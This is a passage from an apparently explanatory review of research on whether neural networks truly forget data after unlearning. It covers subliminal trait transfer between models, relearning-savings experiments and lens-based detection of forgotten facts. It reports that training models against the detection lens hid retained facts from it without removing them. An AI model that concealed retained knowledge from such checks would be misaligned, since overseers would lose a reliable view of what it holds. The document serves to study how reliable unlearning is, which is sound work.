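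A teacher that has unlearned a skill may still leave traces of it in its outputs that a new network can't use. Research on *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it, makes this plausible. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students learned part of a task by copying, on artificial inputs, extra teacher outputs that played no part in the task, but only if they had started from the same random weights as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a similar dependence in language models, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the range of queries is broad enough. The shared starting weights are like the key to an encrypted file, because a student without them can fail to learn a skill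 that the same outputs teach to a student that has them.

What counts as an output also matters. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned a task whose answers were four numbers, then responded to prompts unrelated to the task. The researchers filtered out digits and any words that appeared in the task prompt. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token still acquired some of the skill, while a student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose did no better than always guessing the average. Two models could therefore write the same text even if their probabilities reveal different information.

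### Does quick relearning show that data was stored?

A model might relearn data quickly without having kept any of it, because it is good at learning that kind of data. The second student in the Korean experiment partly controls for this. It had the same knowledge of English as the first, so general skill with language can't explain the difference between them. But the first student may have kept something general about Korean, such as how its writing system works, without keeping the content of any text.

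Deeb and Roger's test largely avoids this problem for facts that nobody could guess, because the retraining never includes the facts the model is tested on. Most relearning experiments instead show the model the lost data again and measure how quickly it learns. This is the "savings" method that Hermann Ebbinghaus used to study human memory in the 1880s, and it needs more careful controls.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed such controls for individual facts. The facts were invented, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Different copies of a language model with 1.5 billion weights had different histories with each fact:

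- *Learned.* The model saw the fact itself.
- *Control.* It saw the name Myrorak and the answer zoridium, but never together.
- *Wrong.* It saw a false answer to the same question.

Zhou then trained every copy on the same series of new facts until the old ones were partly forgotten, and retrained it on each original fact. Early in retraining, the log-odds of the correct answer rose an average of 0.177 nats more for learned facts than for control facts. Training on a wrong answer gave no advantage over the control, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer training steps than learning a new one.

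This is good evidence that the model kept something about the specific link between name and answer, but the effect is small, less than one step out of about four. The forgetting was also incomplete, because before retraining the model still favoured the correct answer more strongly for learned facts than for control facts. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, though Zhou doesn't claim that the adjustment removed the difference entirely.

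Savings can also come from something more general than stored facts. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. After a switch from German to French, the part of the model that processes sound soon became useless for German. Using its output, the original German decoder correctly predicted 25.9% of the next pieces of text, compared with 25.4% when the sound information was scrambled.

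Yet when retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Having learned just any earlier language therefore explains little of the advantage. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers with those of a French-only model. Those layers handle details of sound finer than vowels and consonants, so they can retain something about how German sounds without retaining any particular recording or sentence.

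Retraining may also reveal more about a model as a whole than about any single fact in it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 398 models that had gone through unlearning to forget invented authors. They used the Jacobian lens to measure how often a forgotten author's name was present in a model's activations when the model didn't output it. They then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. To account for new learning, they retrained a model that had never seen the forgotten authors in the same way and subtracted the share of facts it gained. *SHRED* (2026) uses a similar baseline.

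The more often the names were present in a model, the fewer steps it took to recover (rank correlation −0.70). But the lens could hardly predict which individual facts would come back. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few authors reopens it for the others. If so, retraining could show that a model still holds many of its lost facts, but not whether it holds a particular fact that fails to return.

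Training models to lower the lens score directly reduced it from 0.67 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is a model that never saw the authors. But the share of lost facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%, so the training had apparently made the facts harder to detect with the lens without removing them.

How much a model recovers also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models recovered more when the new text resembled the forgotten text in sentence structure than when it was about the same topic. A model that fails to recover forgotten facts may therefore still hold them, and might produce them after retraining on text with a different sentence structure.
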